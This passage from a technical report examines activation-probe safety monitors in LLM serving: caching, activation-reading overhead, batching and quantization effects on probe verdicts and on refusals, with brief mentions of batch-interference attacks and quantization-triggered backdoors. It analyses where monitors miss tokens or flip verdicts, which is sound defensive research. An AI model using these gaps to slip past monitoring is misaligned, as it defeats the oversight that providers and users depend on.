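Recomputing only a sample of requests would take much less computing power. If the *ProbeX* ratio held, a provider that recomputed one request in 20 would need about 6% more computing power (0.95 + 0.05 × 2.2 = 1.06). This wouldn't protect the other 19 requests, but the provider would learn how often a complete reading changes the verdict, and therefore whether closing the gap is worth the additional computation.

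### Storing the hidden states

Another option is to keep the hidden states for as long as the keys and values. Size is the difficulty. Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of Qwen3-8B, a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Saving the states from four layers for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens takes 268 megabytes at two bytes per number:

8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 268 million bytes

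The KV cache for the same prompt takes about 1.2 gigabytes, so the four layers would add about 22%. A probe that reads a single layer would need 67 megabytes, or less than 6% extra. But a probe that reads all the layers, like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe, would need about 2.4 gigabytes on this model, twice as much as the KV cache.

Version 0.18 of vLLM stores hidden states by building on its existing support for draft models, which are small models that guess the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that drafts nothing and writes these hidden states to its own KV cache, which is why prefix caching still works.

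The feature wasn't built for live monitoring. In the first version, a connector writes the states to disk, which can delay other work. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* describes a rival tool that also captures the states of generated tokens, which this feature doesn't do. IBM's *vLLM Hook* adds that the extra draft model leaves less memory for the KV cache.

vLLM-Omni solved its own problem in a different way. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* explains, it keeps the hidden states in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than memory on the graphics processor. The store has the same layout as the KV cache, with one slot for each token in each block, so the position of a cached key also gives the position of the matching hidden state.

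The documentation illustrates this with two sentences that begin with the same four words, on a server with four-token blocks. The first sentence has 12 tokens and fills three blocks. The second has eight tokens. The server finds the first four in the cache and computes the other four. It then looks up the four stored hidden states, joins them to the four new ones, and passes all eight to the next stage. The developers expect the result to be identical to a run without caching. The server doesn't store an incomplete block at the end of a prompt, but this causes no gap because it always recomputes those tokens.

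A monitor could use the same mechanism with some changes. vLLM-Omni saves the final hidden states of each stage, but probes often read a middle layer. vLLM-Omni can also store other outputs that have one row per token, so a developer could add the layer the probe needs. A harder limit is that the mechanism supports only models with a single group of cached data. Hybrid models combine ordinary attention with other mechanisms, such as attention to a window of recent tokens, and LMSYS notes that each has its own rule for what a server can reuse.

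Whichever system a provider chooses, the key-value cache and the hidden-state cache can end up covering different tokens. LMCache keeps hidden states in a separate memory pool. When it discards a block's keys and values, it discards the block's hidden states too. But when the hidden-state pool fills up, LMCache discards old hidden states and keeps the corresponding keys and values. On the next request, the server still skips those tokens, and the store returns hidden states only up to the first missing chunk. If a monitor has to read every token, the server should recompute the rest.

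### Storing the scores

Saving the probe's running score, as in the five-token example, takes far less room. At two four-byte numbers per 16-token block, the 8,192-token prompt needs about 4 kilobytes. A thousand probes would need about 4 megabytes, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for the keys and values.

The drawback of storing scores is that each score is useful only for the probe that produced it. If the provider retrains the probe, the stored scores are out of date, even though the cached keys and values are still valid. The provider must then discard the affected blocks or recompute them when a request next uses them. Stored hidden states remain usable after retraining, because the new probe can read them if it uses the same layer.

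| Remedy | Extra memory for an 8,192-token prompt on Qwen3-8B | Main cost | When the probe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | none | about 2.2 times lower throughput in *ProbeX* | no effect |
| Store hidden states, one layer | 67 MB | memory and copying | the new probe can read the stored states |
| Store hidden states, all 36 layers | 2.4 GB | memory and copying | the new probe can read the stored states |
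| Store running scores | about 4 KB | engineering work | stored scores become useless |

For most providers, storing scores looks like the best choice, especially if the probe reads many layers. Each score's cache key should include the probe version, and the server should delete the score when it deletes the block. If the server matches a prompt to the wrong block, it will also fetch the wrong score, which is one reason a later section examines how reliable those matches are.

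Spanioli and David come close to this design. Their system keeps a small running record for each request and updates it as tokens arrive, so the record stays complete when the server processes a long prompt in several pieces. The record is tied to a request rather than a block, but saving a copy of it at the end of each cached block would be a natural extension.

### What it costs to read activations at all

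All of this assumes that the probe can read hidden states with little overhead when the server does compute them. The probe's own arithmetic is trivial, but reading the states can add a surprising amount of overhead because of how servers run the graphics processor.

Each decode step consists of hundreds of small operations on the graphics processor. If the main processor launched them one by one, the graphics processor would be idle much of the time. Servers therefore use CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command.

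The standard way to read a hidden state is a PyTorch forward hook, which is Python code that runs whenever a layer finishes. When the server replays a CUDA graph, Python isn't involved, so the hook never runs. Tools that rely on hooks avoid this by turning CUDA graphs off for the entire server, which slows down every request, including those that nobody wants to monitor.

*ProbeX* measured the slowdown with one request running at a time. The time per output token rose by 194% in vLLM and by 76% in SGLang. Few providers would accept that for a safeguard whose main attraction is its low overhead. The project avoids the slowdown by recording a small operation in the CUDA graph that copies the chosen layer's hidden states to a fixed place in memory, where the probe can read them. The added time was close to zero.

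Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, which compared ways of copying a model's internal values to the CPU, with seven reading points in every layer. In offline batches, PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60% to the running time, while their library, DMI-Lib, added 0.4 to 6.8%. DMI-Lib copies the values to a separate buffer on the GPU and moves them to the CPU in the background, so the model doesn't have to wait.

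In live serving, DMI-Lib added about 6% on average. An earlier version of IBM's vLLM Hook did much worse in the same tests. Even at one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive, because each hook paused the model while it copied data. These tests extracted the hidden states of every layer, far more than a typical probe needs, and the researchers were comparing their own product with others. Ko and colleagues have since rebuilt vLLM Hook. Since version 1, released in November 2026, it records its readings inside CUDA graphs by default, with what they call "only a small decoding overhead".

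Moving so much data off the graphics processor can also leave some requests unmonitored. When DMI-Lib produces data faster than the connection to the main processor can carry it, the model by default waits until the backlog clears. An alternative policy lets the model keep answering, but the library stops observing some of the requests. This alternative is reasonable for research or performance monitoring, but a safety monitor should use the default, or avoid the bottleneck by computing its scores on the graphics processor and exporting only those.

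GateWatch, Spanioli and David's system, takes the second approach. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a hidden state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Each monitor combines only a handful of these features in a short logical rule, for example that a message is spam if it contains an offer and doesn't end with a personal name. The server computes just the features it needs while each layer runs, and records whether each one has appeared so far.

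With 1,000 such monitors running at once on Google's Gemma-2-9B, vLLM kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput and 99.8% of its KV cache capacity. The running record took less than one kilobyte per request. Most of the monitors were synthetic copies made for the stress test, so the test measured overhead rather than accuracy.

In the same experiments, the monitoring overhead depended heavily on when the server did the scoring. The researchers ran 1,000 ordinary linear probes that averaged over all tokens and all 42 layers. Collecting the hidden states first and applying the probes at the end reduced the server's throughput by 15% and its KV cache capacity by nearly a quarter. Updating each probe's score layer by layer reduced throughput by 4% and cache capacity by less than 1%, and it shrank the record for each request from 588 kilobytes to 3.9 kilobytes.

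These results make it hard to defend last-token probes on overhead alone, since a server can score every token it computes while losing only a few percent of its throughput. They don't show what happens to the tokens the server skips. Spanioli and David turned off prefix caching in their offline throughput tests, so the server computed every prompt in full.

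## Whether batching and number precision change a monitor's verdict

A prompt's hidden states can differ slightly between runs, even when the server computes every token and the probe reads every state. For example, the server may process the prompt alone in one run and alongside 15 other requests in another, and the two runs round differently.

### How a batch changes a sum

Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so adding numbers can introduce a rounding error that depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

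A graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the order of addition depends on the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a small example in which each request needs the sum of four numbers and the processor has two computing units. When the batch has one request, the software splits the sum to keep both units busy. One unit adds the first two numbers, the other adds the last two, and a final step combines the results. With four requests, there is enough work for both units, so each unit adds up whole requests from left to right. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, a request with 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 would get 101 alone and 100 in the batch of four.

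The contents of the other requests don't affect this sum, but their number determines how the software divides the work. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in a September 2025 post, which Willison quotes, that this is the main reason language model services give different answers to the same prompt, because batch size varies with load. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) supports this with a control in which a small model ran twice on the same text, alone each time, and chose the same next token at every step. Its choices changed only when the text ran in a batch of 32.

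Customers of commercial services can see similar variation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of answers from OpenAI's API that occasionally diverged, at a small number of token positions, even with the random seed fixed. An outsider can't tell how much of that divergence came from batching.

### How far the hidden states move

Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers* measured how batch size and number format affect probes. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and in FP32, BF16 and FP16. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 and FP16 both use 16, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range. Khatri recorded hidden states at four depths in each model, for the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of the answer.

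A third of the sentiment and spam probes were linear, and the rest were small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained every probe at batch size 4 and tested it under the other conditions. Some of Gemma's activations were too large for FP16 to represent, so Khatri excluded Gemma with FP16, leaving 768 of the original 864 probes.

In BF16, changing only the batch size moved the last prompt token's hidden state by about 1.3% of its length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In FP16, the change was about an eighth as large for Llama and Qwen, as expected from FP16's three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8). In FP32, nearly all of those two models' prompt states were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes.

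Teams that use the same number format in training and deployment may still have a mismatch if their batch sizes differ. Changing the batch size in BF16 moved Gemma's hidden state by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from switching from FP32 to BF16. Khatri could make this comparison cleanly only for Gemma, because the two larger models needed a different GPU for FP32.

Each batch size acted like a new random draw, moving the hidden states in no consistent direction. The states at batch size 16 were about as far from those at 4 as from those at 8. If larger batches had pushed the states steadily one way, those at 16 would have been further from those at 4.

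A change of 1% in the hidden state usually matters little to a probe. The linear probe in the first section had the hidden state (1, 2, −1), the weights (0.5, 1, −1.5) and a score of 4. If every entry moved by up to 1%, the score could change by at most

0.01 × (0.5 + 2 + 1.5) = 0.04

With a threshold of zero, the verdict would stay the same. A real probe adds thousands of positive and negative products that partly cancel, which can make the score more sensitive than it is here, so the effect has to be measured.

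### How often the verdict changes

Khatri ran each probe on the same examples under two serving conditions and counted how often its verdict changed. The table separates examples where the model wrote the same text both times from those where the text differed. Each row covers 488,070 comparisons.

| Token the probe read | All examples | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
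| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the answer | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token of the answer | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th token of the answer | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the prompt, where the probe read identical text in both runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed. The rate depended on the number format. A different batch size changed 0.14% of verdicts in BF16 and 0.018% in FP16. In FP32, it changed none in 201,960 comparisons across all four token positions.

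Changing the batch size can change the text the model generates. In BF16, it changed the first token of the answer for 2.1% of examples, and by the 20th token the text differed for a quarter of them.

When the text diverged, 12.9% of verdicts had changed by the 20th token, while the share stayed between 0.12% and 0.15% when the text remained the same. About a fifth of the comparisons involved diverging text, and these account for nearly all the changes at that position (0.206 × 12.87% ≈ 2.65%, out of 2.76%). The number format mainly affected how often the text diverged. Once it had, 12.5% to 15.8% of verdicts changed, whatever the cause of the divergence.

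On examples with matching text, probe accuracy also fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th token of the answer. By then, more examples were presumably close enough to the threshold for a small disturbance to change the verdict.

### Why accuracy hides the changes

A provider that checked only the probe's accuracy would miss most of the changes in its verdicts. Suppose a probe classifies 900 of 1,000 messages correctly. On a second run over the same messages, 14 of the correct verdicts become wrong and 14 of the wrong ones become correct. Accuracy is still 90%, although 28 messages got a different verdict.

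Khatri found much the same pattern. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed between runs, about nine times the average accuracy difference of 0.31 percentage points. At the prompt, the ratio was about two. AUROC changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points, so the ranking was almost equally good in both runs.

For a misuse monitor, a changed verdict means the service blocks a request one time and allows it another. Khatri therefore recommends testing a monitor on the same examples under different serving conditions and reporting how often the individual verdicts agree.

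### What an attacker could gain

At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts moved from the first class to the second and 6,813 moved the other way, so a new batch would be about as likely to hurt an attacker as to help.

A favorable batch also helps a request get past the monitor only if the request already scores close to the threshold. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports the same restriction in a model's choice of tokens. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, all at the 4.3% of steps where the model's two leading candidates were almost tied.

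Only the provider knows which requests score near the threshold. It could send those just below it to the second stage of its cascade, which would recheck most of the requests that rounding could push under the threshold. Judging by Khatri's figures, few prompts would fall into such a narrow band, though a provider would have to measure this on its own traffic.

Batching can also affect whether the model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran harmful and ordinary prompts through three small models at different batch sizes. Automated scoring suggested that 0.51% of results on safety prompts changed. Kadadekar read the candidate cases and attributed most of them to scoring errors, which lowered the rate to about 0.16%. In a larger, automatically scored test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. In that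 test, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal, and 81 changed from refusal to compliance.

Kadadekar also varied the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect on refusals. This is weak reassurance, because the test could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 changes found, 28 were towards compliance. That imbalance justifies a larger test, but 31 changes are too few to establish a risk to a real service.

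### Limits of the evidence on probes

Khatri used small batches and padded every request in them to the same length. A busy service mixes prompts and half-finished answers of very different lengths, often across several processors, and its software may divide the sums differently. The study also stopped after 20 tokens of each answer. Real answers often run to hundreds, so their text has more opportunities to diverge.

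Khatri used mild tasks and no attacker. Each probe was also trained only once, so we can't tell from the study whether retraining a probe from a different random start would change more verdicts than changing the batch size does.

All three models are dense, so every token passes through all of their parameters. Many of the largest models have a different design, in which other requests in the same batch can matter more.

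### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have a set of smaller networks, called experts, in place of one large network. A router scores the experts for each token and usually sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model of this kind, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token.

Rounding can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models. If two experts have almost the same router score, a tiny numerical difference can change which one processes the token, and the two may produce quite different results. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as a way small rounding differences can cause large changes in the output.

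Direct measurements are still scarce. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) counted how many different answers each model gave as the batch changed. A dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave one answer, and a dense 14-billion-parameter model gave two. Among mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B also gave two, and gpt-oss-20b gave three or four. The models differed in size, family and serving software, and the experiments didn't record which experts the router chose, so the results can't show that routing caused the difference.

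In some mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the same batch affect routing even with perfect arithmetic. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) examined models that limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. When an expert is full, the layer drops the remaining tokens or sends them elsewhere, so one customer's request can change how the model processes another's. In a toy experiment on Mixtral, the researchers made the model get a simple sum wrong by controlling every other request in the batch and the order of the requests. Mixtral has no such limit by default, and the attack worked only after they added one. Removing the limit prevents the attack. Shuffling the batch or raising the limit also stopped it in their tests, but neither is guaranteed to work.

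*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) covers expert-choice routing, a more exposed design in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. Each customer's tokens therefore compete with other customers' tokens to be picked.

Later work found that the problem extends beyond routing. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built a tool that examines a model's computation and proves whether one request can influence another in the same batch. They found more than 200 models on the public sharing site Hugging Face that unintentionally allowed this because of dynamic quantization, which chooses a rounding scale while the model runs and can base it on the whole batch. The paper's attacks require someone to alter the model's architecture before deployment, which an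 ordinary customer can't do.

In several large mixture-of-experts models, requests in the same batch seem not to affect each other except through rounding. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts through each of three such models, including DeepSeek-V3, first alone and then in a batch of 32. With rounding effects controlled, the answers and token probabilities matched exactly. They would probably not have matched if routing had depended on the batch.

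Some newer speed improvements would bring the dependence back. A server has to load every expert that any token in the batch needs, and *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens needs 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 needs 95%. Loading them takes much of the decode time. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes choosing experts based on the whole batch, so that the server loads fewer. *BASE* (2026) sets a fixed limit on the number loaded and selects those whose use changes the layer's output least.

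With either method, the other requests in a batch may cause a token to go to a different expert, which could change its hidden state by more than rounding error. Both methods apply to decoding, so a probe that reads only the prompt should be unaffected. No published study appears to have measured the effect on probes that read the answer. A provider that adopts such a method should retest its monitor.

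### What batch invariance costs

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. A batch-invariant kernel always divides a sum in the same way, however many requests are in the batch. In the four-number example, it would always add each pair separately and then add the two results. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, require the result to be identical to the last bit, regardless of the request's position in the batch.

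Batch-invariant kernels can remove the rounding effects described above. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a model's answer had seemed to depend on the batch. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 changed label again, while none did with the batch-invariant kernels.

Serving programs already offer batch invariance as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta, but lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware and a range of tested models, including the mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. According to an earlier version of the vLLM documentation, the feature required an Nvidia H100 or newer. SGLang introduced its own version in September 2025, at first only for dense models. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the same prompt gave three or four different answers over 50 trials in normal mode and one answer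 in the new mode.

The mode's main drawback is that it is slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide each sum. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger slowdown in vLLM with very large models. One decode step went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, and throughput fell by as much as 74%.

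The CoRun system keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then fills empty places in the decode batch with dummy entries. The same decode step took 32.6 milliseconds. Fixing the batch size works well when the batch is nearly full, as in large offline jobs, but wastes most of the computation when few customers are active. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens at full speed, checks them with a fixed calculation, and goes back when the two disagree.

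These methods make a probe's verdict repeatable within one setup, but they don't make the probe more accurate. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, the software and the processor type stay the same, and real services often use several types of processor. A new kernel can also break batch invariance without anyone noticing, because the usual tests check only speed and approximate correctness. Bao and colleagues tested 83 published kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. When they added a check for batch invariance to the agents' work, the share of correct kernels that passed it rose from 68% to 92%, and the kernels kept 92% of their speed advantage.

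For a probe on the prompt, a slowdown of a third or more is a lot to accept to prevent one changed verdict in 1,300. A probe on the answer would benefit more, and Khatri suggests a less demanding option for it: the provider can run the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions and apply the probe to that. The same answer will then always get the same verdict, though the model may still write a different answer next time. Because the additional pass comes after the text is complete, it can't replace a monitor that stops a harmful answer halfway through.

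## Whether a monitor stays valid on a quantized endpoint

An endpoint is the address through which customers reach a particular model. A provider may test a model and its monitor in BF16, then serve a quantized version with eight or four bits per parameter to save memory. Quantization rounds the parameters the same way for every request, so any error it causes will last until the provider fixes it. Batching noise, by contrast, varies from run to run, and it rarely changed a prompt's verdict in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

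Quantization may cause the probe to misclassify the model's hidden states, and it may also cause the model to refuse fewer harmful requests. A provider has to test for each problem separately, because a probe can keep working in a model that has stopped refusing many harmful requests.

### How frozen probes fared

In June 2026, Duan tested linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four tasks: recognizing harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and dangerous requests among safe ones that sound dangerous. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsets of the examples and tested them after up to 12 changes to the model. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer, training subset and change.

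Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and an unusable probe as one whose AUROC ended up below 0.70.

| Change to the model | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0 |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0 |
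| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by keeping the original parameters fixed and training small additional matrices, called an adapter. A server can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the parameters. Duan found almost no difference between the two, so the damage came from the fine-tuning, not from how the server applied the adapter.

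QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a four-bit model, damaged the probes most, although the same four-bit format barely affected them without the adapter. A provider that fine-tunes a quantized model to recover lost quality should therefore retest every probe, as it would for any other fine-tuned model.

The probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all the changes, 57% had a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for dangerous requests. Duan suggests that details such as a phone number may occupy minor directions in the hidden state, which fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also retrained how the model handles personal information, which probably degraded these probes further.

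### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, but a service acts on whether a message's score crosses a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful messages whose scores cross that threshold. To measure recall at a 1% false-positive rate, researchers set the threshold so that 1% of harmless messages exceed it.

A probe can lose all of its recall with hardly any change in AUROC. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages, and 60 of the harmful ones exceed the threshold that allows ten false alarms. After an update, 20 harmless messages score above every harmful one. Each harmful message now ranks below at most 20 more of the 1,000 harmless ones, so AUROC falls by no more than 0.02. But the threshold that keeps false alarms to ten is now higher than every harmful message's score, so the probe catches none of them.

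Duan's results show a milder version of this. For the harmful-prompt probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points. For the high-stakes probes, AUROC fell by 0.014 and recall by almost 12 points. The personal-information probes lost more AUROC, 0.089, but only about seven points of recall.

These recall figures pool all 12 changes, and two-thirds of the combinations involved fine-tuning, so we can't use them to measure how much recall a probe loses to quantization alone. They are also imprecise, because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples and the 1% threshold therefore depended on only one or two of them.

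A provider should also check the threshold it uses. If quantization lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but fewer harmful messages would reach the old threshold.

### Further tests of quantized probes

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) followed Duan's design with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a single task, recognizing unsafe prompts. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with Duan's. Its standard probes lost 0.2 points of AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, at four bits and 0.3 at eight. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they lost 3.6 points at four bits and 2.3 at eight, mostly at one of the six layers. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC more in both models, by 5 to 10 points.

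The result for the smaller model is a reason to do at least some testing of quantized models. An average over six layers can also hide serious damage at the one layer that a provider's probe uses.

*ProbeX* tested quantization on live servers. Eight-bit floating-point weights, an eight-bit KV cache, and the four-bit formats AWQ and GPTQ did not damage its probes. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose a rounding that does little harm to the model's output. A cruder four-bit method, which rounds every parameter to the nearest level without any such correction, damaged one probe. The AUROC of the probe for personal information fell by 0.23 at layer 20. A commercial provider would have little reason to use this method when better four-bit methods are freely available.

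*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured the distance between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread of those states. In Llama-3.1-8B, this distance changed by at most 4.4% across 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

The evidence that ordinary quantization does not harm probes is fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from linear probes on open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. *ProbeX* also tested a 70-billion-parameter model. No provider appears to have published a comparable test of the probes that monitor its commercial models.

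### Whether the quantized model still refuses

Refusals are less robust to quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) examined whether a team can assume that a quantized model is still safe if it still writes good answers. Kadadekar measured the quality of ordinary answers and the share of harmful requests refused for 51 pairs of a model and a number format, drawn from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

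In nine pairs, quality fell by less than two percentage points or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. In a tenth pair, quality fell by just over two points and refusals fell by 11. Seven of the first nine pairs were among the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ.

| Model and four-bit format | Change in answer quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
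| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |

All four would have passed a check of quality alone. A team also couldn't use the relationship between quality and safety to correct for this, because it ran in opposite directions in different models for all 36 combinations of quality and safety measures that Kadadekar tried.

A language model graded the answers, which could have introduced errors. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade 11,470 of them. The two graders agreed on 90%, and none of the ten problem cases changed category. The more serious limitation is that the largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the major commercial services.

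AWQ and GPTQ left *ProbeX*'s probes intact but removed many refusals in Kadadekar's tests. The projects used different models, but Kadadekar's measurements show that both effects can occur in the same model. Kadadekar estimated the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, in the model's hidden state. In every four-bit model examined this way, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even where refusals had fallen sharply.

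A plausible explanation is that the model's hidden states still distinguish harmful requests but no longer reliably lead to refusals, though Kadadekar's tests didn't establish the cause. Messenger found a similar pattern in a publicly shared model fine-tuned to refuse less. Its hidden states still clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts, yet its compliance rate on 20 harmful prompts was 97%.

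A provider therefore can't treat a probe that still works as evidence that the model is still safe. Weaker refusals affect the third of the four conditions for evasion, which is that the model gives the harmful answer. They also make the monitor more important, because it has to stop requests that the model would have refused before quantization.

### Compressing the KV cache

Compressing the KV cache can make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, even if the provider leaves the parameters at full precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the harmful requests it refused with a 16-bit cache and counted how many it answered with a compressed one.

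With a four-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so a team monitoring perplexity would have noticed little change. The safe number of bits varied widely, as Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at six bits while Gemma-2-9B still worked at three. Larger models generally tolerated more compression, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lost nearly all its refusals at two bits.

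The researchers attribute the problem to quantization sharing one scale among many numbers. For example, one entry in the key vectors might range from −70 to 70 and another from −1 to 1. If the two share a four-bit scale, the available levels might be −70, −60 and so on up to 70, so every value of the smaller entry rounds to 0 and its information is lost. If refusals depend on that entry, they degrade, even though the error is tiny compared with the vector as a whole. Giving the smaller entry its own scale would preserve it.

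Separate scales don't help every model, because in some, refusals depend on the large entries, which already have enough levels. The damage can also be concentrated in one layer or spread across many. In Qwen-2.5-7B, compressing the cache of just one layer to three bits reversed 69% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, compressing a single layer reversed more than 10% of refusals for 33 of the 48 layers.

Xu and colleagues based an audit on these differences. The provider compresses one layer at a time to find which layers matter for refusals, then tests whether separate scales help at the most sensitive one. Depending on the result, it uses finer scales, keeps the sensitive layers at 16 bits, or does both. The audit takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and needs no retraining. The changes chosen this way recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and slowed the model by less than 1%.

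These losses are accidental side effects of compression. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can also deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after it is quantized. But this requires control of the model's weights before deployment, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have.

### Testing the version that customers use

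The most direct remedy is to run both safety tests on the version customers will use, with the same parameters, cache format and serving software. A simulation may not be close enough. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, a simulated eight-bit cache reversed 0.2% of refusals, while vLLM's real eight-bit floating-point cache reversed 7.1% in the more precise of its two formats and 30.3% in the coarser one. The floating-point formats reversed more because they use some of their eight bits for scale, leaving fewer for digits.

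Probe tests should measure recall and false alarms at the threshold used in deployment, and model tests should count refusals directly. Kadadekar recommends running the safety tests alongside the quality tests, so that nobody uses good quality results as a reason to skip the safety tests.

A team with many quantized versions can decide which to test first with a check that takes less work than full safety testing. Kadadekar noticed that models that refused less often also stopped opening their refusals with the same stock phrases. Using a score based on such changes, Kadadekar flagged all ten problem cases for full safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. The score was calibrated on the same models, so another team would have to recalibrate it before relying on it.

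Duan trained a model to predict which probes would degrade after an update, using only information available beforehand. When only 30% of probes could be retested, choosing them by these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did.

### Checking a probe for drift

*ProbeX* describes a quick test for whether a frozen probe still fits the served model. The test runs labeled examples through that model and subtracts the average hidden state of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones, which gives a direction that separates the two classes in that model. It then takes the cosine similarity between this direction and the frozen probe's weights and divides it by the same similarity computed for the BF16 model.

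If the similarity were 0.60 in BF16 and 0.57 after quantization, the ratio would be 0.95, and the probe would probably still work. A ratio near zero means the probe's weights no longer point along the difference between the classes. The team can run this check on labeled examples it already has.

In 53 test cases, the check identified every broken probe with no false alarms. But few probes broke, and the idea for the check came from these same cases, so it needs to be tested on new models. The check also does not test refusals.

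### Repairing a probe without new labels

When a probe does fail after an update, retraining usually restores it. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

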